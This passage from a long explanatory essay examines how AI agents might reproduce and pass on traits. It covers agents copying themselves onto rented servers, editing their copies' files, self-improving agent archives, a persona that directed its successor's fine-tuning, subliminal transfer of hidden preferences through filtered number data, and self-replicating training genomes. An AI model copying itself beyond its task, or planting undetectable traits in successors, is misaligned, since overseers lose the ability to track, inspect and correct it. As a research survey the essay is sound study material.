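Defenders of the genet view answer that asexual plants do well only for a while, because they can't produce new combinations of genes when conditions change. That may be true, and a uniform line of agents would face the same danger, but a lineage that eventually dies out has still had generations. The botanist Torbjörn Fagerström proposed counting both seeds and new ramets as offspring, and measuring a generation from one growing tip to the next rather than from seed to seed. By the same rule, an agent's exact and altered copies are all one generation below it.

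Clarke's own test gives the objection more support. It treats a collection as an individual to the extent that some mechanism stops its parts from differing in heritable ways that affect their success. A pig passes because it grows from a single cell, which keeps its cells genetically similar, and because mutations in most of those cells are lost when the pig dies. A fleet of agents would also pass if its operator kept resetting every member to one master file, since selection would have nothing to act on within the fleet. BobClaw and its copy have no such mechanism, and either can edit its own files the next day. Clarke also allows individuality to exist at several levels at once, so a fleet can be an individual while we still count its members as agents.

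The case for calling this copying growth is stronger when the copies can't succeed or fail separately. Clarke observes that two things that can only multiply in step can't differ in fitness. If a company runs one agent on a thousand servers, sends each request to whichever server is free, and can only switch them all on or off together, then adding another server is like a tree adding a branch.

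## Editing prompts, memory or scaffold

An agent can produce a descendant unlike itself without changing any weights. If BobClaw had reworded one sentence in its 50 kilobytes of identity files while sending them to the new server, the second agent would have started with a new instruction. It could then have passed that instruction to its own copies. An edit reaches later copies only if the copying step sends it.

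### What the copy receives

An OpenClaw agent keeps most of its files in a folder called its workspace. BobClaw's identity files were there, so an edit to them would have reached its copy. According to Bau Lab, OpenClaw adds these files to the model's prompt on every turn, but by default it first truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters. A line in the part left out could pass through many generations without affecting any agent, until one shortened the file.

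Even the notes an agent sends to its copy may be wrong for the copy's server. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, describes a file for technical details of the agent's surroundings, such as the machines it can log in to. A copy may inherit entries that are correct only for its parent's server. Unless the agent also sends its logs of past sessions, the copy won't inherit habits that exist only in those logs.

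A copy may or may not inherit its parent's tools. OpenClaw stores skills, or instructions for particular tasks, either in the agent's workspace or in a folder shared by all agents in the same installation. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) notes that a skill can include scripts that run directly on the machine. An agent that copies only its workspace will pass on a script stored there, but not one in the shared folder. The name of the agent's model is in a separate configuration file, so the copy might start on a different model. If BobClaw had fixed a bug in its own installation of OpenClaw, its copy would still have had the bug, because the copy used a fresh download of the public version.

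An edit to a file that the agent never copies is not heritable, even if it greatly changes the agent that made it. Developers can partly determine in advance which edits are heritable. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a design that fixes the persona file for the agent's lifetime but lets the agent switch between working folders. If such an agent passed on only its persona file, its tenth copy would start with the same text as its first, whatever the parent had done in between.

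### Edits with and without a copying event

Suppose BobClaw copies itself on Monday, adds the line about keeping a rent reserve on Tuesday, and copies itself again on Wednesday. Only Wednesday's copy has the line. Tuesday's edit did not start a generation, because it added no agent. It was a mutation that BobClaw could pass on only by copying itself again. If its server had failed on Tuesday night, the line would have been lost before reaching any descendant.

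BobClaw could instead leave its own files alone and write the line only into Wednesday's copy. This is reproduction with mutation, because a new agent starts with an altered file while its unaltered parent keeps running. Either way, Wednesday's copy has the same files and belongs to generation 1.

OpenClaw encourages agents to edit themselves. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the default persona file, which includes the words "These files are your memory. Read them. Update them." In their experiment, the researchers denied every agent permission to change its persona file, to prevent personalities from drifting. That setting would not stop an agent from writing a different file for its copy. The researchers also mention online reports of agents creating second-generation agents by themselves, but they did not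 investigate these.

### Archives of self-edited agents

Better evidence of reproduction with mutation comes from laboratory systems that save each working version of an agent in an archive. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a single agent that wrote and repaired code. Its model stayed fixed, but the agent could rewrite its own prompts, tools and control flow. In each round, a control program picked a parent from the archive. A fixed procedure analysed the parent's test logs and proposed one new feature, which the parent added to its own code to produce a child. Children that ran and could still edit code joined the archive, and the program discarded the rest.

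An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its test score and fell with the number of working children it already had, but never reached zero. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, up from 20% for the founder. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Current models start far above these scores, but the method has had several successors.

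The archive holds saved code, but each child ran on at least ten test tasks, and the program could run it again later to produce children of its own. An archived child is therefore more like a dormant organism than an unused backup. The parent also remained unchanged, so each child that entered the archive was one generation below an agent that could still reproduce.

A child that the founder produces in round 70 still belongs to generation 1, so eighty rounds are not the same as eighty generations. In Hyperagents, a successor system, one agent's saved notes compare "Gen55" with "Gen64", but these numbers follow the rounds of the run. Hyperagents measures a descendant's distance from a particular ancestor by its depth in the family tree.

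Keeping the parents made a practical difference. On SWE-bench, the best agent's lineage twice included a child that scored worse than its parent, but later descendants of those children outperformed all their ancestors. A comparison run kept only the latest working version, so one bad edit made further progress harder. That run was closer to a single agent changing in place than to a population.

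In *Hyperagents*, first published in March 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let children inherit changes to the editing procedure itself. Each hyperagent is a program containing a task agent, which does the assigned work, and a meta agent, which writes modified versions of both. On a test of predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because descendants learned to answer in the required format, which the founder failed to do. When each child replaced its parent, the median score stayed at 0.

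The researchers then moved evolved hyperagents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and let the meta agent produce new task agents for 50 rounds. Moving both the meta agent and the task agent raised the score by 0.63. Moving only the meta agent raised it by 0.62, and moving only the task agent raised it by 0.10, though that last figure is very uncertain. Nearly all of what was useful to inherit was therefore in the meta agent, which writes the offspring. A good meta agent doesn't improve its own agent's test score, but it spreads because its offspring score well and inherit it.

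Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, a system that Salesforce researchers described in August, put a stricter condition on children. The model again stays fixed while the scaffold, prompts and notes evolve. A component called the proposer adds a small edit to a parent's files, and the system compares how often parent and child solve each task. Write Δ for the child's success rate on a task minus the parent's. Then:

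g = the sum of Δ over all tasks

R = the sum of the losses alone, counted as positive numbers

The child qualifies if g is above zero and R is no greater than a set tolerance. Suppose the parent solves three tasks in 100%, 60% and 0% of attempts, and the child solves them in 80%, 60% and 60%. Then g is 0.4 and R is 0.2, so the child qualifies if the tolerance is 0.25 but not if it is 0.1, even though it is better overall. An AI verifier then reads the test records and accepts or rejects the child. The child must pass another test before it can steer the search.

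DarwinX can also merge the edits of several agents into one child, which it keeps only if the child solves every task that any of its parents solved. On 41 command-line tasks not used for selection, four specialised agents solved between 24 and 27 each, and a merged agent solved 28. On a set of web applications, the system rejected every merged child, but success rose from 43.5% to 93.0% along one main line of descent. Merging makes a child's generation number ambiguous when its parents belong to different generations. A child with parents from generations 3 and 5 could be counted as generation 4 or generation 6.

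| System | Parent | Child and its variation | Selection rule | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An archived coding agent | The parent's code plus one feature that the parent wrote | High scores and few working children raise the chance of being picked | A fixed program using benchmark scores |
| Hyperagents | An archived task agent and meta agent | A version of both parts that the parent's meta agent modified | Much the same | A fixed program using test scores |
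| DarwinX | One or more archived scaffolds with their prompts and notes | The parent's files plus a small edit, or a merger of several agents' edits | An overall gain with limited losses, which further tests must confirm | Benchmark checkers and an AI verifier |

The agents in the first system, and in the main experiments of the second, could not edit the program that chose among them. In *DarwinX*, the researchers wrote the rule that turns scores into offspring, which makes them more like a breeder who sows seed only from the heaviest plants. The paper still describes the process as natural selection "meant literally, not as a metaphor", because nobody picks the winners by hand. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so the populations evolve, but different traits spread. These agents left descendants because they did well on tests, whereas BobClaw's descendants would have to find servers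 and pay for them.

### Whether a trait survives a change of model

In all three systems, parent and child normally used the same model, so a difference in their files could show in their behaviour. An agent that rents its model has no guarantee that its copy will run on the same one. If the copy runs on a different model, it may behave differently even if it receives all the text.

Better tools seem to carry over fairly well to other models. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On o3-mini, its scaffold scored 33% on SWE-bench, against 23% for the founder's scaffold. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 59.5% and 19%. The inherited edits helped both models, but the gain on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about four times as large.

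Personality is less dependable. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words among four agents with the same model but different persona files, and from 92 to 216 words among five agents with the same default persona but different models. The persona had the larger effect, but the researchers had written the personas to be very different, including one that was supposed to speak rarely. They didn't test whether each persona kept its character on a second model.

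Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, did move one text between models. The text described an assistant that never breaks rules and recorded three occasions when it had resisted pressure to do so. The researchers gave the text to three models, presented them with workplace decisions and then pressed them to reconsider. Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs with the text, 5.8 percentage points more often than without it, while GLM and DeepSeek showed no clear effect. All three already followed the rules more than nine times in ten without the text, which left little room for improvement.

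Asking the copy would not have revealed this, because every model in every run promised strong commitment to the rules before it faced a decision. An observer has to watch how a copy behaves to know whether it has inherited a trait.

Other tests found similar limits. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) scored how consistently a persona affected behaviour across three games. A score near or below zero means that the persona's effect changed from game to game. A "confident and decisive" persona scored +0.73 on a LLaMA model but −0.15 on GPT-OSS. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 personal attributes on small open models and concluded that a persona's effects can be predictable on one model without carrying over to others.

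The effect of changing models also depends on how an agent's memory is stored. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compared several ways of storing the same history. When facts were stored in a table-like structure with fixed categories, changing the model that wrote them made almost no difference to accuracy. With free-form notes, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points when the models were switched in one direction and fell by about 13 in the other. BobClaw's notes are free-form text, so a copy on a new model might make better or worse use of them than its parent did.

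Logs can pass on habits that came from a model's weights. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model took over the session history of a 4-billion-parameter one. On shopping and travel-planning tasks, it then less often mentioned budgets or checked its work, doing so nearly as rarely as the smaller model. A copy that receives its parent's logs could therefore pick up traits of a model it has never run on.

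Some traits depend on more than one file. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the personas and memories of two agents, one of which had an authoritarian persona. On a scale from 0 (the average agent) to 1 (the authoritarian agent's most extreme behaviour), each hybrid differed from the original authoritarian agent by more than 0.2. Neither the persona nor the memory alone reproduced the whole trait, so an agent that passes on only one of them may produce offspring unlike itself.

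Selection can act most steadily on a difference in text when parents and copies use the same model. If they don't, a trait may skip a generation. For example, a copy running on GLM could pass Kang's text intact to its own copy on Gemma, where the effect should reappear. To avoid this, an agent could send the name of its model with its text, or train the persona into the weights if it has them.

### Inherited part or surroundings

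An agent's descendants may depend on something that it made but did not put in their files. Rainey argues that something a lineage produces becomes part of what it inherits only if offspring reliably receive it through the link with their parents. His example is a society in which each child gets an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. The stable rule for passing the system on matters more than the system itself. Dams and tools can outlast their makers and affect later generations, but they usually remain part of the environment.

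Rainey developed this criterion for humans who come to depend on AI, but it also works for agents. Suppose BobClaw writes a script that finds cheap servers. If it includes the script whenever it copies itself, the script is an inherited part. If it puts the script in its installation's shared folder, any agent there can use it, related or not, but a copy on another machine can't. The script is then more like a beaver's dam, which benefits whatever lives in the pond. Publishing the script would make it part of everyone's surroundings, although an unrelated agent could still adopt it and start passing it to its own copies.

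Under the criterion, a file can be inherited even if the parent does not send it. For example, BobClaw might store its script at a private address and write that address into its identity files. Each copy would then download its own parent's version, so the script would be inherited. The public OpenClaw code is also downloaded, but it is the same for every lineage.

A rented model is also part of the surroundings, but a copy can inherit the choice of model if it receives its parent's configuration file. If agents that rent a cheaper model can afford more copies, selection will favour the setting that specifies that model, even though no agent passes on the model itself.

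All lines in DarwinX share one memory. The system adds lessons to it after each test and consults it before editing any agent. A child that the system rejects leaves no offspring, but the lessons from its test can still improve later agents. By Rainey's criterion, this memory is part of the agents' surroundings. The notes would count as inherited if each line kept its own and passed them only to its own children.

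Rainey doesn't say how often transmission must succeed to count as "reliable", but the rate matters. Suppose BobClaw's descendants include the server script in three out of four copies they make, and an agent without it never recovers it. The script is still heritable, because agents with it have more offspring with it than other agents do. But it will die out, even though it helps every agent that has it, unless those agents leave at least a third more copies than others to make up for the copies that lack it.

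## Fine-tuning a copy

An agent that has its own weights can give a copy a trait that doesn't depend on any prompt. If BobClaw ran on an open-weight model, it could collect examples of an agent turning down purchases to protect its rent reserve, train a copy of its weights on them, and start a second agent with the result. The second agent would tend to save even if someone deleted the line about rent from its files.

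### What happens in a fine-tuning run

A fine-tuning run starts with an existing model's weights and a set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. For each token in an example answer, the model calculates a probability, p, that this token comes next. The training program then calculates the loss:

loss = average of −ln p over all the answer tokens

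A token that the model gave a 1% chance contributes 4.6 to this average, and one that it gave a 50% chance contributes 0.7. The program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many such updates, the model is more likely to write answers like the examples.

Many runs leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the program adds to them. In the most common method, LoRA, a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and columns becomes W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. An agent could send its copy only the adapter, and the copy could download the public model itself, much as BobClaw's copy downloaded OpenClaw.

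### When the new generation begins

An agent reproduces with mutation if it trains a copy of its weights and starts a second agent on the new weights while it keeps running on the old ones. BobClaw also reproduced with mutation when it wrote a new line into its copy's files but not its own. If an agent instead saves the new weights over the old ones and restarts, it has changed itself without reproducing.

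An agent that loads an adapter for its own use has changed in place, and can reverse the change by unloading it. If a second agent starts with the adapter on another server, a generation has passed. Two agents on the same server can share one copy of the base model while using different adapters. They may leave different numbers of descendants because of their adapters, but a fault in the shared model would stop both, so they are only partly independent.

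The start of the new agent is a better marker of a generation than the training run, because one run can supply the weights for two agents, which may then have different fates, or for none if nobody uses the result. One could argue for counting the training run instead, since it creates the heritable difference and takes far longer than starting a program.

It also gives the same count whichever order the steps happen in. Suppose BobClaw starts an exact copy on Monday, and the copy fine-tunes itself on Tuesday. BobClaw could instead fine-tune the copied weights on Monday and start the copy on Tuesday. Both sequences end with BobClaw and one altered agent in generation 1. In the first, however, the copy ran unaltered for a day and could have made unaltered copies of itself in that time.

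### A persona that planned its own offspring

*The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what an AI system might treat as itself, tested whether a model with a particular persona could direct the fine-tuning of its successor. The persona, which the paper calls Awakened, came from Reddit. Its prompt tells the model that its purpose is to become something rather than to be useful.

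The researchers made a parent by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 224 conversations that supported the persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then asked the parent what a successor should preserve and turned the answers into a specification, which included ten topics, ten behaviours and eight things to avoid. Following the specification, Claude wrote the user's side of 50 new conversations and the parent wrote the replies. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on only those 50 conversations.

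A preference score measures the effect. Each model rated seven possible identities from −2 to +2 without the persona prompt, and the score is its rating for Awakened minus its average rating for the other six.

| Model | Rating for Awakened | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | −0.50 | −1.08 |
| Parent | +1.50 | +0.88 |
| Offspring | +2.00 | +1.38 |

The average rating for the other six identities stayed at about 0.6 throughout, so nearly all of the change was in the rating for Awakened. The offspring gave Awakened the highest possible rating. With only four trials per model, the difference between the offspring and its parent may be chance, but both rated Awakened much higher than the original did.

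A second test measured whether the parent could tell its own answers from its offspring's. When both models used the persona prompt, the parent chose correctly in 29 of 50 cases (58%). This is not clearly better than guessing, because a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 72%.

The recognition result is also weak evidence that the training passed on the persona, because the prompt alone was enough to produce a convincing imitation. When the parent compared its answers with those of the original GPT-4o using the same prompt, it correctly identified its own only 22% of the time. When the offspring answered without the prompt, the parent identified its own answers in 49 of 50 cases. The preference scores are better evidence because no prompt could have produced them.

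Resemblance wouldn't establish descent in any case, because a stranger could give GPT-4o the prompt from Reddit and get something much like the parent, even though the parent played no part in making it. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) argue in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* that the identity of an artificial self depends on its present contents and their roles, regardless of its causal history. That may be a good way to decide whether two agents are the same self, but it doesn't show whether one produced the other.

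The persona transferred less well to a different model. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the same 50 conversations, and its preference score rose by 0.17, from +0.25 to +0.42, compared with a rise of 2.46 for GPT-4o. The conversations contained replies in GPT-4o's style, which probably made the test harder.

The experiment produced a new model with a difference that came from its parent. It didn't test whether the offspring could pass the persona on, since there was only one generation of offspring. It also didn't test whether the persona affects how many offspring a model leaves. The researchers built the parent and ran the training, and Claude did part of the planning and writing. The parent only specified what to preserve and wrote the replies.

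### Family resemblance among public models

The offspring in this experiment had two possible parents. Its initial weights came from the original GPT-4o, and its persona came from the fine-tuned model that wrote its training conversations. If we trace descent through what differs between agents, the fine-tuned model is the parent, and GPT-4o is a shared resource like the public OpenClaw code.

Public records usually trace descent through model weights instead. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and can record which model each one modifies. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Its 18 direct offspring were five fine-tuned models and 13 compressed versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their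 own. Across the site, adapters and compressed versions were far less likely than fine-tuned models to have offspring.

These are families of files, and a file that nobody runs isn't an agent. People also choose which models to modify, as breeders do. Even so, the records show how offspring differ from their parents when thousands of developers fine-tune each other's models.

Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, such as licence, language and task. They counted the terms in each entry, gave more weight to rare ones, and scored how closely the proportions matched. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the reverse, because two siblings would differ by both sets of changes, while each would differ from the parent only by its own.

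This is probably because fine-tuned models tend to change in the same direction. For instance, they list fewer languages than their parents and more often list only English. The licence changed between parent and offspring in 15% of cases, and the task changed in 23%.

This kind of shared change doesn't prevent selection. In the earlier example, where every copy's saving rate fell by 0.05, siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, but selection could still act.

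The study did not compare the models' weights or answers, so it can't show how faithfully their behaviour was inherited. Some of the resemblance may come from publishing tools. About 30% of the offspring's descriptive pages contain wording that marks them as automatically generated, so two siblings uploaded with the same software could have similar pages but behave quite differently.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

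A parent that writes its offspring's training examples may pass on traits that no reader could find in them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the animal, they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the teacher's answers. The student tended to name that animal as its favourite more often than a control student did.

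The effect was larger in Alibaba's Qwen than in Google's Gemma, and nearly absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. For three animals, Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. Some other traits transferred strongly. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control.

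A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers could pass on a preference. The model's fondness for owls equals a, and the number it writes equals a + b. Both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, so it now writes 1 instead of 0. Training a student that also starts from zero to write 1 raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student acquires half the teacher's fondness for owls from the number alone. A student whose number depended on weights unrelated to owls would learn to write 1 without acquiring the preference.

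Real models have billions of weights, but Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for students that start from the same weights as their teacher. They found little transfer between different models, which suggested that transfer might require shared starting weights.

A shared base model helps transfer but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting weights, training data, size and design of small models. They counted a transfer when a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. With number lists, this happened in 86% to 97% of runs when teacher and student shared a base model, and in 14% to 48% when they did not. The typical successful transfer was 10 to 35 percentage points with a shared base and 1 to 6 without one.

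With larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction for three animals. An agent that trains a different model on its own number lists may therefore pass on little or nothing to it. But when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full token probabilities instead of the numbers it chose, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage.

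*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from training small adapters. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, which is evidence against this as a general explanation.

This kind of inheritance can also pass on a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and found that students often gained preferences similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than they gained the teacher's own preference. An agent's offspring could therefore share a trait that neither the agent nor its training examples display.

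### Ten generations of fine-tuning

One successful transfer doesn't show that later descendants will share the trait. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to like owls and had it write 30,000 number lists. They kept only the answers made of digits and punctuation, and used these to train an adapter on a fresh copy of the same base model. Each new model then wrote the lists used to train the next.

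The first model mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions about animals. Across three lineages, the average rate of owl mentions fell to 55.6% in generation 1 and 21.1% in generation 10. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After generation 1, each generation's rate was on average about a tenth lower than the previous generation's. The preference would fade unless selection made up for the loss, as with the server script that some copies lacked.

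The three lineages are not a random sample, because Vo and colleagues chose the first model in two of them for how much of its output survived the filter. Among eight models trained in the same way with different random seeds, the surviving share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, the first model wrote mostly words when asked for numbers, and the preference didn't reach its offspring, so a trait can hinder its own inheritance by making the model's output less usable as training data.

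A descendant may also carry the trait without showing it. All the training used Qwen's standard opening instructions in the prompt. When the researchers removed them, the generation 10 models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. Yet their internal activity differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the preference. When the researchers added a generation 10 model's difference to the original model's activity, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of answers, even without the instructions. Vo and colleagues did not test whether a model that shows no preference can still pass it on.

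Under Hugging Face's way of recording descent, all the models in this chain would be siblings in a single generation, because each one modifies the same Qwen model. Counting by the source of the preference instead gives ten generations. This count is more useful here because it explains why owls became rarer from one model to the next.

The decline can also occur with data other than number lists. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracked seven traits, including sycophancy and hopelessness, as models trained repeatedly on their own ordinary writing. Vo and colleagues report that the traits usually held steady or faded, and that in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the writing got worse.

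### Inheriting the training examples

In these chains, each model started again from the base and learned only from its parent's output. Hintze proposes an alternative that the study did not test. An agent could copy its weights, pass on a set of training examples, and fine-tune the copy on an altered version of the set. The copy would keep its parent's abilities, and the altered examples would supply the variation that exact copying lacks. Each copy would need one fine-tuning run, which takes much less compute than training a new model from scratch.

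Hintze points to related work in which models write their own training data, or populations of adapters evolve on a fixed base model, but knows of none in which the training examples themselves are inherited, mutated and selected. Hintze would call such a lineage Lamarckian.

The examples would be an incomplete record of what such an agent inherited. Suppose BobClaw trains its copy on 50 conversations, one of which recommends keeping a rent reserve. If the copy deletes that conversation before training its own offspring, the offspring may still keep a reserve, because the conversation has already changed the weights it starts from. Restarting every generation from the public model would make the deletion effective, but each agent would then have to relearn everything else in the set.

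## Training a new model from inherited instructions

A parent could also write a program that builds an untrained model and trains it, without passing on any of its own weights. The parent could include this program in the training text so that the new model learns to write it too. This is closer to biological reproduction than copying files or fine-tuning is, because organisms also build each offspring afresh from inherited instructions.

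### Using one description twice

If a machine's offspring is to reproduce in turn, it needs the instructions for building the machine. This raises a puzzle, because the instructions would then have to describe a machine that contains a full copy of the instructions, which would contain another copy, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way out in the late 1940s. His machine uses its description twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as data to copy without interpreting it. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, sets out the steps. A constructor, A, builds any machine X from its description, d(X). A copier, B, duplicates any description. A combined machine, D, runs A, then runs B, and attaches the copied description to the new machine:

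D with d(X) produces X with d(X)

If we give D its own description, d(D), then X is D, and the result is a second D with its own copy of d(D). The second D can do the same.

Neither A nor B can reproduce itself alone. A can build another A from a description of itself, but the new A has no description to work from. B can copy any description it receives, but the description does not reproduce itself, because B does the copying.

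The two uses can happen in either order. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a version in which the copier works first. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, assumes that reading a description destroys it. The copier therefore makes three copies: one to build from, one for the offspring, and one for the parent to keep so that it can reproduce again. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a neural network that follows the same scheme. Its 27-instruction program decodes the description, rewinds the tape that holds it, and then copies the description. Every generation is identical.

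Doubrovinski points out that offspring in this scheme inherit changes to the description but not changes to the machine, because their machine is built from the description. We can therefore identify which part of a system is its code by altering each part and checking whether the offspring inherit the change.

### A model that writes its own training program

Hintze applied von Neumann's scheme to small language models. The description is a piece of Python code called the genome. A control program, called the box, takes every genome through the same cycle:

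1. The box runs the genome in an empty folder, where the genome writes a training program.
2. The box runs the training program on a file containing the genome. The program builds a network and trains it to write out the genome after the prompt "Let there be life!"
3. The box gives the trained model this prompt and collects what it writes, which is the next genome.

The model samples each character from the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes writes a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations. The box doesn't inspect or correct the genomes, and it stops programs from reading each other's folders, so a child can't obtain its parent's weights.

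Even a model trained from an exact copy of its parent's genome usually has different weights from its parent, because its training starts from different random numbers. It still counts as an exact copy for the purpose of descent, because the genome is all that the parent passes on.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which has 1,791 characters and trains a network of about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations, collecting 20 offspring genomes from each model and continuing with the first that worked. The three sets of 20 contained 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, which corresponds to about one error per 5,000 characters. The other 17 genomes all failed, and no new model ever ran from them. One of them saved its model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", a name that the box doesn't look for.

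Since every mutation was fatal, the experiment couldn't show that offspring inherit mutations. Hintze therefore added 1,027 characters of comments, which Python ignores. In one working descendant, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs." All 20 of its offspring carried the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them. The error was heritable, but selection would neither favour nor oppose it.

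Other models could write such genomes too. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, but none of the 18 models that ran locally did, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. Von Neumann expected a limit of this kind. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes him on a "minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative", meaning that a machine below it can only make machines simpler than itself. But a model needs much less capability to inherit a genome than to invent one, so a network of 1.2 million weights can pass on a program that it could never have written.

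### Selection for accurate copying

Hintze started a population from a deliberately poor copier to test whether selection could improve the copying. Only about 5.5% of this founder's offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 short lines of arithmetic that set the size of its network, the length of its training and its learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Python treats these lines as comments, but the training program reads them, so an error in one usually shifts a setting slightly rather than breaking the program.

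The population had 100 places. In each generation, every organism received a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It used C trillion to train its own model and one trillion for each offspring, so:

number of offspring = 40 − C, rounded down

The box pooled all the offspring, working or not, and drew 100 at random for the next generation. An organism could therefore get more working offspring into that generation by using less of the budget on training, which left more for producing offspring, or by copying more accurately, so that more of its offspring worked.

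Over 16 generations, average copy fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92%. The population nearly failed in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms worked. Two mutations produced most of the improvement. Each deleted a line break, merging two lines of arithmetic into one that the program couldn't parse and therefore skipped.

| Organism | Training cost (trillions of operations) | Offspring | Exact copies |
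|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation widened the network, which made training require more computation and reduced the number of offspring. It spread anyway because six times as many of the offspring were exact copies. The second mutation raised the learning rate. All 88 working organisms in the last generation descended from the founder through both mutations.

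In an earlier run, Hintze had selected parents in proportion to how few resources they used for training, without counting how many of their offspring worked. One mutant had lost its lines of arithmetic and barely trained its model. Because it used so few resources, it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. This mutant had more offspring than any other organism in the run, but its fitness was zero when measured by working descendants.

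### Selected and unselected parts of a genome

A genome can carry text unrelated to copying. Hintze gave three genomes different kinds of extra text and followed each for a hundred steps or more. At every step the chosen child replaced its parent, even if the child was worse. Each step was therefore one generation, unlike a round in the archive systems.

One genome carried a table of 64 letters that controlled the player in the block-catching game. A model that memorises its genome well would rarely vary this table, leaving little variation for selection to act on. The training program solved this by showing the model eight versions of the genome at once, with about one in 16 table letters replaced at random. The model learned to write the rest of the genome reliably but to vary the table, so a typical child differed from its parent in about four letters.

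At each step, the researcher's software scored the tables of 20 offspring and continued with the best one that could itself reproduce. Within eight steps, the player outperformed any possible player without memory. At step 107 it played perfectly, whereas random changes to the weights had stalled far short of that. On average, 16 of an organism's 20 offspring matched it exactly outside the table, because the inherited program confined their mutations to the table, where changes could improve play.

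The other two lineages, in which selection favoured accurate copying that used little compute, show what happens to text that is not selected for its content. One genome contained an abridged version of Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master". Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and some of its words, shrinking from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Selection may have contributed to this loss, because a shorter genome also takes less compute to copy. The same lineage cut its training compute more than 20,000-fold, partly by losing the component that lets a language model relate each character to earlier ones. It could still recite its genome by storing which character belonged in each position.

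The remaining genome held 100 facts as questions and answers. A model trained only on the genome copied every line but couldn't answer any questions, so the training program also taught it each answer separately. The first model answered all 100. After 300 steps, 26 lines had changed, including one that now read "Sporo played at Wimbledon? tennis", and the model answered 84.

Even the copying machinery can decay where selection doesn't protect it. In the game-playing lineage, which gained nothing from efficient training, a mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for training. Another at step 97 damaged the code that varied the table, so it could no longer introduce three of the 12 possible letters.

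### Teaching a child what its parent knows

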